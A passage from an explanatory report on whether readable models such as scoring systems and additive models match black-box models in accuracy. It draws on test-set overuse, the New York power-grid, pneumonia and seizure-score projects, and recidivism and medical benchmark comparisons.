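| 500 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The gain due to luck grows slowly as more versions are tried and shrinks quickly as the number of cases increases. With 1,000 cases, however, trying even ten versions can produce a gain by luck that is larger than the 1% difference between the algorithms in the power-grid project.

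The table applies when the analyst fixes all the versions in advance. In iterative work, the result of one round determines what the analyst tries in the next, and the error in the held-out scores can be much larger. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the two situations for *k* models scored on *n* held-out cases. When the analyst fixes the models in advance, the error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). When the analyst chooses each model after seeing earlier scores, it can grow as fast as √(*k* / *n*), because the analyst can combine many small chance gains.

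Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with a procedure that resembles feature selection. They generated 10,000 features of pure noise and decided each outcome at random, so no model could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. They used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one model. The model's accuracy was over 63% on the held-out cases and 50% on fresh data. The held-out score was too high because the same cases had already been used to select the features.

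Trying many versions inflates the score less when the versions are similar. Two models that are right and wrong on nearly the same cases will have nearly the same score, so trying both adds little chance of a high score by luck. If two independent models each had 80% accuracy, one would be right and the other wrong on 32% of cases. If every pair among the 50 versions differed in this way on only 5% of cases, the average gain from luck would fall from 2.8 points to about 1.1.

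Real models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues examined 66 models built for ImageNet, a test of image recognition. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Successive versions of a hospital model that differ by one feature are probably even more alike. This similarity gives less protection if the analyst rebuilds most of the features, or uses the same held-out cases to choose between a scoring system and a neural network.

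An expert's reasons can also limit the damage. When a doctor suggests a change on medical grounds and the analyst keeps it regardless of the score, luck doesn't affect the selection, but it matters as much as before if the analyst keeps only the suggestions that raise the score.

### Remedies, and how much overfitting occurs

The simplest remedy is a final test set that the analyst uses only once, as in the potassium example. Its score is an unbiased estimate of the model's performance however many rounds came before, provided its cases resemble those the model will be used on. Those cases cannot be used to build the model. If the analyst dislikes the result and changes a feature, the set becomes ordinary held-out data, and a new final test needs new cases.

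Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative, a reusable holdout algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst works freely on the training data and uses Thresholdout to check each result against the held-out data without seeing that data directly. If the training and held-out scores roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added. After a fixed number of such disagreements, it stops returning scores. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although reported scores could be off by up to 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 features carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good model.

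The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most hospitals have. Under the paper's formula, 50 checks accurate to within 5 points, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence, would require about 50 million held-out cases. The experiments worked with looser settings, but the proof does not cover them. For a project with a few thousand patients, an untouched test set is more practical.

The best evidence on how much overfitting occurs in practice comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. During a competition, entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data, but their scores on a private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. They rose together, even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions, whereas severe overfitting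 would have raised the public scores but not the private ones. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but typically of less than 1 percentage point.

This is more reassuring for large datasets than for small ones. In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found five with unusually large gaps between public and private test scores. Three had a public or private test set of about 200 cases or fewer. Another had about 4,000 cases from only seven people. In the fifth, the organisers had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. Many medical projects have fewer, or have many rows from each of a few patients, so the low rate of overfitting on Kaggle may not apply to them.

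Tuning a black box carries the same risk. Analysts try many combinations of settings, such as the number and depth of its trees, and keep the one with the best held-out score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, re-analysed tuning runs from seven large studies to see whether the final settings did worse on new data than settings the search had already found. Among runs where tuning could bring a noticeable gain, about 60% had no such loss, while in about 10% the final settings did worse than those the search had started with.

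In the data that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, the odds of some loss were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible model that combines many decision trees, as for elastic net, a type of linear model. Losses were also more common with 500 cases than with 5,000, and repeating the cross-validation on different splits reduced them. A simple model therefore has some advantage over a flexible one if the search is equally extensive for both.

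Researchers often do not put equal effort into tuning the models they compare. Taking a scoring system through 50 rounds while running a black box once on its standard settings gives the scoring system more chances to score well by luck, and tuning only the black box does the reverse. Equal effort might make the errors cancel out, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test data.

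Automatic tuning is also easier to check. To measure how much the search inflates the accuracy estimate, a computer can repeat the whole search on different parts of the data, each time without access to the cases used for the final score. An expert who has already seen the model's errors can't forget them, so a fair test of human feature work needs new data or a new expert.

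## Reports from projects: power grids, pneumonia and seizures

### Manhole fires in New York

*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes a collaboration between Columbia University and Con Edison, the city's power company, that began in 2004. Analysts ranked the manholes of the Bronx by their risk of fire or explosion, using records that ended in 2008. They then tested the ranking on new data, the events of 2009. Three of the paper's fifteen authors were Con Edison employees.

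A manhole can smoke, burn or explode when the insulation on its low-voltage cables breaks down. Con Edison wanted to know which manholes to inspect and repair first, though many of its engineers doubted that anyone could predict these events. The company had plenty of records, but nobody had designed them for prediction. Cable data came from the accounting department, and Rudin says some of it dated from the 1890s. Reports of past events came from trouble tickets, the shorthand notes that dispatchers type when something goes wrong. Dispatchers misspelled addresses and wrote "service box" in at least 38 ways.

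To find out which cables ran into which manholes, the analysts matched the accounting records to a separate list of manholes. A direct match worked for only about half of the cable records. After correcting spellings and block codes, and choosing the nearest manhole when several were possible, they matched about three quarters. Using a histogram, they then found that about 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, and they used these to track down further errors. They kept a ticket's location only if the street address was within 200 metres of the manhole named in the ticket's text.

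The analysts changed both their features and the outcome they tried to predict after working with Con Edison's engineers. At first they judged how serious an event was by a code on the ticket, such as MHF for a manhole fire. When experts labelled tickets by hand, their labels disagreed with the codes. The analysts then estimated seriousness from the text, using clues such as the ticket's length, phrases like "smoking lightly", and mentions of cable sizes, which suggest that a crew replaced a cable.

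The engineers' first answers were sometimes wrong. They expected predictions for roughly the next 60 days to be useful, so the analysts began with that period. But insulation can take months or years to break down, and the analysts found it almost impossible to time events so precisely, so they switched to predicting events over a whole year.

The team also had to deal with leakage. Crews often add neutral cables, which normally carry no current, when they repair a manhole after a serious event. The cable records showed only the recent state of the grid, so a high share of neutral cables was a sign of a past fire rather than a future one, and the analysts could not use it as a feature. In related work on transformers and cable joints, some models made perfect predictions because faulty timestamps placed the consequences of a failure before the failure.

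To check a ranking, the analysts studied individual manholes. Each case study took days until the team built a tool that assembles a report on any manhole, including the reasons for its rank. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes how the tool helped the team remove outliers and falsely predictive features.

The final model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a manhole its score. An algorithm called the P-Norm Push chooses the weights that make this penalty as small as possible:

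penalty = Σ over quiet manholes [ Σ over manholes with an event e^(quiet manhole's score − other manhole's score) ]^*p*

The inner sum is large for a quiet manhole that scores higher than manholes where something happened. Raising it to the power *p* gives the worst errors more weight. If the inner sum is 10 for one quiet manhole and 5 for another, the first counts twice as much as the second when *p* is 1 and 16 times as much when *p* is 4. The algorithm therefore concentrates on the top of the list, where repair crews would start.

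In the blind test, 18 of the 27,212 manholes in the Bronx had a serious event during 2009. The top 10% of the ranking contained 8 of them, where about 2 would be expected by chance. The next 10% contained 2 more, which is no better than chance. With so few events, the true share that such a ranking would catch in its top 10% could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%. The ranking clearly beat guessing, but Rudin and colleagues give no result on this test for a black box or for an earlier version of their own model, so the test cannot show how much the rounds of feature work added.

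Rudin's figure of at most a 1% difference in performance between algorithms on a static dataset comes from this project. She gives no data for it and does not name the algorithms or the measure of performance. In the 2012 paper, Rudin and colleagues make the same judgement without a figure. They call data processing the key to success and write that any reasonable algorithm will perform well if the features and outcomes are well constructed. Their judgement deserves some weight because it comes from fifteen people who spent years on the data, but readers cannot check it.

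The closest thing to a measured gain from better features is in predicting failures of feeders, the high-voltage cables that supply the local networks. In 2005, the 15% of feeders that the model ranked most at risk accounted for less than 30% of feeder failures. By 2008, the top 15% accounted for over 60%. This is a large improvement, but the two figures come from different years' failures. The team also changed how it selected training examples and began refitting the model every four hours, and the paper does not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of better features.

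One of the changes came from the engineers, who thought that some measurements, such as those of power disturbances, might be informative only shortly before a failure. The analysts had been taking these measurements from a period that ended too early, so for feeders that failed, they switched to readings from just before the failure.

Rudin writes that the most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few features. But the analysts computed about 300 features for the feeders, and the algorithm they describe for that model doesn't normally discard any. An engineer could understand each feature but could hardly keep the whole sum in mind.

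### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Rich Caruana had worked on the project.

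A less accurate algorithm, which produced readable rules, had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care.

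The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. They worried more that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had found, for example a low predicted risk for pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It also treated asthma as protective, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

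Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They fitted an additive model with a curve for each of 46 features and heat maps for 10 pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original researchers had not flagged either. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. They also noticed that missing readings had distorted the curve for heart rate.

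In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said that the 1990s neural network had probably also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had known because the readable rules did not include them. The earlier researchers' fear of hidden faults was therefore reasonable. The case also shows that one readable model can miss faults that another exposes.

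Caruana and colleagues proposed two ways to repair how the model handled asthma. An analyst could remove asthma's effect from the model without refitting it, or an expert could redraw the effect so that asthma raises the risk. If the analyst instead deleted the feature and refitted the model, part of the effect could shift to related features, such as wheezing. But the paper reports no accuracy for a repaired model. A proper test would require data on asthma patients whom doctors had sent home, and sending patients home to collect it would be unethical.

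The correct version depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the original model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

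The 2015 paper compares the AUCs of five models on the pneumonia data and on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting algorithm | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

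The additive models did at least as well as the black boxes on pneumonia. But only about 470 of the 4,352 test patients died, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and the order of the top models is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out the old neural networks. Caruana and colleagues write that these had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them level with the best additive model.

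On the second problem, the best additive model tied with the best black box. It had more than 4,000 terms, so nobody could review it the way Caruana and colleagues had reviewed the pneumonia model. Instead, they took three patients and examined the six terms that added most to each one's predicted risk.

Features designed by experts lowered accuracy in the pneumonia project. In the 1990s, medical experts had carefully divided each measurement into ranges that made clinical sense, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The logistic regression in the table also used the ranges, so most of its deficit of 0.014 could come from the handmade features rather than the model's simplicity.

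The paper includes neither a second round of fitting nor a count of the hours spent on the review. It is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous fault, but it does not test whether repeated rounds raise accuracy.

### A seizure score that doctors can memorise

Critically ill patients can have seizures without visible convulsions. Doctors detect these with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous monitoring is costly, and hospitals have few machines. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun and colleagues built a score to show which patients are at risk. The team included neurologists as well as Ustun and Rudin, and used data from Emory, Brigham and Women's, and Yale hospitals. Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B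 model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017) reports that the data covered 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients.

The score, 2HELPS2B, has six items, and its name is a memory aid for them.

| Letters | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 hertz (cycles per second), with one type excepted | 1 |
| E | Occasional epileptiform discharges, such as isolated spikes | 1 |
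| L | Any of three patterns: periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of an L pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may be the start of a seizure | 2 |

Five of the six items are patterns that a trained reader has to recognise in the recording. The reader reduces the millions of voltage readings in an hour of EEG to a handful of yes-or-no answers. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025) traces the score to the standard terminology of the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society, so specialists had done most of the feature engineering before anyone fitted this model. The project is therefore better evidence for the value of expert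 features than for repeated rounds of feature engineering.

An algorithm then chose the items and their points. According to Research Triangle's *Duke researchers help create machine learning scorecard for seizures that's saving lives*, Rudin and Ustun had already developed the algorithm for other applications. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, a reference page for doctors, gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4 and 88% for 5. These figures follow the usual formula for scoring systems, with a starting value of −3.

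Medical Xpress reports an AUC of 0.819. The Hospitalist, covering an earlier conference talk by Aaron Struck, gives 0.821 and says predicted and actual seizure rates differed by 2.7% on average. Struck considered the 2.7% more relevant because doctors act on the risk itself. These figures don't show how a black-box model would have done with the same six items or with the raw signal.

In a second study, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) tested the score on further patients and used it to advise how long to monitor them. The remaining risk of a seizure fell below 5% after 1 hour of recording for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for a score of 2 or more. The paper is indexed as a retrospective study, so it did not compare patients monitored with and without the score,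 although the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scoring system predicts seizure risk in hospitalized patients* (2020) calls it a large multinational trial.

Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), who were not on the original team, later evaluated the score at a three-campus hospital system in Texas (*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*). They added the score and the recommended monitoring time to EEG reports, then compared the two months before the change with the four months after it for patients with scores of 2 or less. They reported a 22.5% cut in monitoring time, short of their 30% target.

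That figure matches the fall from 28 hours in December, the higher of the two months before the change, to 21.7 hours in February, the lowest month after it. The averages that Valaparla and colleagues give for each score imply a smaller fall over the whole period, from about 26.6 hours to 22.6, or 15%. Doctors also continued to monitor patients for much longer than the score recommended:

| Score | Hours before | Hours after | Hours recommended |
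|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26 | 24 |

Most of the low-risk patients with more than 24 hours of monitoring were in intensive care with brain injury after cardiac arrest, and their doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery. QxMD states that the score does not apply to patients after cardiac arrest, yet such patients made up about 7% of the Texas sample.

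None of the 101 low-risk patients had a seizure during monitoring, and all 18 adults who had one had scored above 2. At the published risks, though, about 17 of the 101 would have had a seizure within 72 hours. Monitoring usually stopped after about a day, and the later check of patients' charts could find only seizures that staff had seen. Either the score overstates the risk at these hospitals or some seizures went unnoticed. The study also had no comparison group over the same months, so the training sessions and reminders that came with the score could explain part of the shorter monitoring.

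The Texas study measured hours of monitoring, so it couldn't test the claim in Research Triangle's headline that the score saves lives. Its clearest result is that a hospital can put a readable score into routine reports and that doctors will partly follow it. Researchers have since looked at other uses. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examines whether the score is related to recovery and death in hospital, and cautions that such uses need careful validation.

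### Which faults needed a readable model

None of the three projects had a control group. Testing whether reading a model improves it more than other work does would take a second team with the same data, experts and hours, but with a black box and tools for probing it. Without that comparison, the best available evidence is how the analysts found each fault, because some of their methods are also available to people who use black boxes.

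| Fault | How it came to light | Could users of a black box have found it the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Cables matched to the wrong manholes | A histogram of cable lengths | Yes |
| Unreliable codes on trouble tickets | Experts labelled tickets by hand | Yes |
| Faulty timestamps | Predictions that were too good to be true | Yes |
| Asthma as protective | A readable rule, and later an additive model | Not without a second, readable model |
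| Chest pain and lung disease as protective | An additive model | Not without a second, readable model |

The New York faults in this table were found through the data, experts, or suspicious results. The corrected data would also have helped a black-box model. Reading the model may have contributed more than the table suggests, since the manhole reports included reasons for each rank and helped the team remove misleading features. But the published accounts do not distinguish between what the analysts learned from the model and what they learned by studying the records closely for several years.

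The pneumonia case is stronger, because accuracy alone did not reveal the problem there. A defender of black boxes could reply that analysts should fit a readable model to find such faults, correct the data, and then use the neural network. The 1990s rules missed some faults, which is a good reason not to trust that procedure completely. However, an additive model would have revealed more of those faults, and no one has reported a direct test of the two approaches on these data.

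These reports also come from researchers with an interest in the approach. Rudin co-wrote both the power-grid and the seizure papers, and Caruana helped develop the additive models he recommends. Both know their projects better than any outsider could. Teams whose feature work failed have less reason to publish, so three successes cannot show how often the approach succeeds.

Con Edison used to test feeders by putting them under high voltage, so that weak parts would fail during the test rather than in service. As part of the project, Rudin and colleagues compared the tested feeders with a control group that Con Edison had rated equally vulnerable but left untested, and found that the direct-current version of the test brought no benefit. Con Edison then adopted modified tests, and the feeders given those tests did better than the control group. The paper reports no similar comparison for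 the feature work.

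## Comparisons of algorithms on fixed tables of data

Researchers usually compare algorithms by running them on the same table of cases and features and measuring their accuracy on held-out cases. These comparisons test a black box and a readable model on equal terms, which the project reports do not. If the readable model scores lower, the cause must be its restricted form or the way its algorithm searches for a good fit.

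Comparisons on fixed tables cannot test iterative feature engineering, because nobody changes the features after looking at a model. In *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026) describe this limitation in a benchmark built from relational databases. The benchmark includes a "data scientist" baseline, in which a person builds features by hand and then fits boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). That person followed a fixed sequence of steps, whereas data scientists normally refine their features after seeing how the model does. Hayler and colleagues therefore regard the baseline as a reproducible reference, not as the best that manual work can achieve.

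A fixed table already contains the results of earlier feature engineering, so algorithms that perform equally well on it might not do so on the raw records.

### Predicting reoffending

The three-rule list that matched COMPAS predicts a new charge within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Angelino and colleagues tested their algorithm on 6,907 people from Broward County, using ten-fold cross-validation. Its rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between folds. Predicting that nobody would be charged again would have been right 54% of the time, so neither method predicts very well.

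This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a simple model, because the two methods used different features. The rule lists used 13 yes-or-no features, while COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions. Some of those answers are probably wrong. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all COMPAS surveys contain an error. The rule lists also had the advantage of being fitted to Broward's own records. The result is still useful to a court choosing between these two tools.

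Angelino and colleagues also did a little feature engineering. They replaced the broad age groups in the published data with narrower ones for people under 26, and two of the three rules depend on these. They dropped race after finding that none of the best rule lists used it. The comparison with COMPAS does not show how much the new age groups added.

Criminologists already disagreed about complex models. Berk and Bleich held that they predict reoffending substantially better, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden found no real advantage over logistic regression, provided that people had prepared the data properly. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) tested nine methods on data about 33,796 prisoners released in 15 American states in 1994, including one method that built scoring systems with at most eight features. The table gives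 the AUCs of five of the methods for predicting arrest within three years of release, measured on held-out data.

| Arrest for | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Scoring system | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Drugs | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
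| Sexual violence | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The scoring system's AUC was within 0.02 of the best method's on every problem except fatal violence, where it was 0.08 below that of boosted trees. Only 0.7% of the prisoners were arrested for a fatal offence, about 80 people in the test data, so each AUC for that problem has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and the true gap could be larger than 0.08 or much smaller. Logistic regression on all 48 features did about as well as boosted trees on every problem, although a formula with up to 48 weights is harder to use than a card.

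The single decision tree, a readable model, did badly, and so did the random forest on the rarer crimes. This is partly because of how Zeng and colleagues calculated the AUC. They fitted each method 19 times, changing how heavily it was penalised for missing a reoffender, and drew the ROC curve through the yes-or-no predictions of the 19 models. A method that predicts "no arrest" for everyone under all 19 penalties scores 0.50, even if its risk estimates would have ranked prisoners fairly well. The poor results in the table are therefore weak evidence against trees and forests in general.

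Zeng and colleagues had also done most of the feature engineering before they compared the algorithms. They reduced the original database's 6,427 columns per prisoner to 48 yes-or-no features, such as whether the prisoner had five or more previous arrests. They could not have tested a black box on all the original columns, because many of them describe arrests after release, which is what the model has to predict. The algorithms therefore nearly tied on engineered features, and the study has no results for raw features.

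The yes-or-no features may have limited some of the complex methods. When Zeng and colleagues included exact values such as age in years, most results changed little, but a support vector machine, another kind of black box, improved by 7.7% on fatal violence. The database also had no employment history and almost nothing on education, and fewer than 14% of prisoners had a usable entry for drug treatment. A tie on such a table shows that the methods use poor information about equally well, but not which of them would gain more from better information.

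Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with newer methods. (This is a different group from the one that built GAM Changer.) They predicted six kinds of reoffending over six months and two years, for 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky. The gaps in AUC between the best readable model and the best of the other models were small:

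| | Within two years | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.003 to 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.026 |
| Kentucky | 0.007 to 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

A gap of 0.01 means that the better model correctly ranks one more pair of people in every hundred. Chance could explain even the largest gaps in Broward, where, for example, only about 80 people had a new drug charge within six months. Kentucky has enough data that a gap of 0.007 over two years is probably real. Complex models also did slightly better than linear ones there, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset may be the reason. This fits the theoretical expectation that flexible models benefit more from additional cases.

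The Broward figures only partly compare readable models with black boxes, because Wang and colleagues counted ordinary logistic regression as non-interpretable on the grounds that it can have too many terms to follow. On the two-year problems, a linear model was the best or joint best of these "non-interpretable" methods for four of the six kinds of reoffending. XGBoost, a black-box version of boosted trees, was the best for the other two.

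The most readable models lost some accuracy. For general reoffending in Kentucky, the RiskSLIM algorithm produced a card based only on the defendant's number of previous arrests. It gives one point for at least two arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. The estimated risk rises from 12% with no points to 73% with all three. RiskSLIM did worse in Kentucky than the other readable methods, and on this problem it was 0.003 behind the public scoring system that Kentucky's judges already used. The readable models that came closest to XGBoost were larger. One adds up 28 yes-or-no terms based on 14 features.

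Wang and colleagues chose the cut-offs for these terms by fitting an explainable boosting machine and finding where its curves showed sharp changes in predicted risk. They then gave the resulting features to two simpler, readable methods. This is close to a round of feature engineering as Rudin describes it, and it is evidence that analysts can use one readable model to create useful features for another. But XGBoost did not receive these features, so the comparison does not show whether they would have improved its results too.

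The source of the training data mattered more than the form of the model. When Wang and colleagues trained models in Kentucky to predict general reoffending within two years and tested them in Broward, the complex and linear baselines lost 0.035 to 0.060 in AUC. When they trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, the baselines lost 0.051 to 0.086 and the readable models lost 0.046 to 0.120. Part of the loss may come from differences in the data, since the Kentucky records counted only charges that led to a conviction. Even so, an advantage of this size from local training data could help explain how three rules fitted to Broward matched a tool that companies sell across many states.

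Rudin co-wrote all three of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. However, the Broward data are public, and anyone can check the rule lists.

### Predicting medical outcomes

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (2019), Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 medical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The studies contained 282 comparisons, and the reviewers assessed whether each one was fair to both methods.

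In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the 137 at high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on the logit scale, where the logit of an AUC is log(AUC / (1 − AUC)). With a difference of that size, if logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, machine learning has one of about 0.85. Machine learning's advantage appeared only in the comparisons that were more likely to be unfair, which supports Rudin's suspicion that published comparisons exaggerate the differences between algorithms.

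Although the average difference was zero, the models could still differ on individual problems. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.18, so at an AUC of 0.80 the true average difference could be almost 0.03 in either direction. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate features, with 8 patients with the outcome per feature. Flexible models have little chance to show an advantage on so few cases, so the result may not apply to much larger projects, like that of Rajkomar and colleagues.

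The review also compares two traditions of statistics, which is not quite the same as comparing readable models with black boxes. The most common machine learning method was the classification tree, which appeared in 30 of the 71 studies, and a small tree is easy to read. Most studies reported the AUC, but 56 did not check whether predicted risks matched actual rates.

A later review, *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, covers 12 studies. The reviewers rated three at high risk of bias, and in all three the researchers had given the machine learning model and the logistic regression different features, which makes a comparison unfair. The reviewers also checked whether both models received measurements such as age in the same form, a condition that the pneumonia comparison by Caruana and colleagues did not meet.

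*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will fail to recover even after doctors have removed the clot and restored blood flow. The regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine learning models had a mean AUC of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The reviewers nevertheless write that machine learning was generally as good as logistic regression or better.

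The two statements can both be true because the averages come from different studies with different patients, and a model tested on easy cases will score higher whatever its form. Comparisons within a study are more informative, and the reviewers cite two in which machine learning was slightly ahead. They suspect that small samples and overfitting caused the wide range of the machine learning scores. Most of those models had limited testing on patients from elsewhere, so even an AUC of 0.98 is weak evidence that a model would work well at a new hospital.

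### How errors in a comparison create gaps

Unfair comparisons also occur outside small medical studies. Hayler and colleagues examined recent work on the database benchmark and found errors larger than most gaps between readable and complex models in the recidivism studies.

Some errors came from giving models information they should not have had. On one of the benchmark's databases, some researchers let their models use data recorded after the official cut-off date. When others tested the same model without the later data, its AUC fell by more than 0.10 on two tasks. In early 2026, the benchmark's maintainers found leakage in another task and corrected the outcomes, which lowered the AUCs of the affected methods by 0.02 to 0.06. Researchers who copy older published scores may therefore be comparing a new model on corrected data with an old one on faulty data.

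Other errors put the rival method at a disadvantage. Two teams tuned the new neural networks they proposed, but compared them with published results for an untuned network. In a later version of the benchmark, a boosted-tree baseline received only empty values at test time and scored an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. A reader who saw only the final table could have concluded that boosted trees were useless for the task.

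Hayler and colleagues responded by rerunning the methods under common rules, with about the same amount of computing to tune each one. They modelled their approach on TabArena, an established benchmark for single tables. The top-ranked model uses TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model (a large network trained in advance on many tables that needs little or no further training on a new one). Their company, Prior Labs, released both the benchmark and the winning model, so they have an interest in this result.

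The ranking does not show how a readable model would compare. But the black boxes in the recidivism and medical comparisons are mostly random forests, boosted trees and older neural networks, so a readable model that tied with XGBoost in 2020 may not tie with the best black box of 2026.

### Clinicians choose the laboratory tests

Few studies vary both the features and the model. Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) did so in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, where they predicted death in hospital for 7,777 intensive care patients with a diagnosis of asthma or a prescription for asthma medicine. They report that 49% of these patients died, a surprisingly high share for intensive care. They held out 1,555 of the patients for testing.

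The researchers chose features by searching the records for sequences in which a patient had a laboratory test, then a drug or procedure, then the same test again. A change between the two results might show how the patient responded. The search found 753 patterns, and three of the researchers judged which made medical sense for asthma. They kept 82, which involved 11 laboratory tests. The models used either these 11 tests or a larger set of 42, and some also used the patient's age group, sex and ethnicity.

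| | 42 tests | 11 tests chosen by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tests only | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees, tests only | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, with age, sex and ethnicity | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees, with age, sex and ethnicity | 0.74 | 0.73 |

This completes the four-way comparison. The clinicians' selection barely changed either model's accuracy and didn't narrow the gap between the two. With 1,555 test patients, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so differences of 0.01 are too small to be meaningful.

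Adding age, sex and ethnicity narrowed the gap from 0.05 to 0.01. One possible explanation is that the boosted trees had been picking up indirect signs of age from patterns in the test results, which logistic regression could not do until age was added as a feature. A researcher who compared the two models on laboratory tests alone would have overstated the advantage of the boosted trees. However, thinking of adding age did not require inspecting a model, so this result supports including obvious features more than it supports repeated rounds of feature engineering.

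The 11 tests chosen by the clinicians were much better predictors than a similar number chosen purely by statistics. Roe and colleagues also ranked the tests by how strongly the patterns containing them were related to death. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.56 with the top 8 tests, 0.60 with the top 16, and 0.64 with the top 32, which matched its AUC with the clinicians' 11. The ranking was also a poor guide to medical relevance. The reviewers considered only four of the 20 highest-ranked patterns involving procedures to be relevant to asthma.

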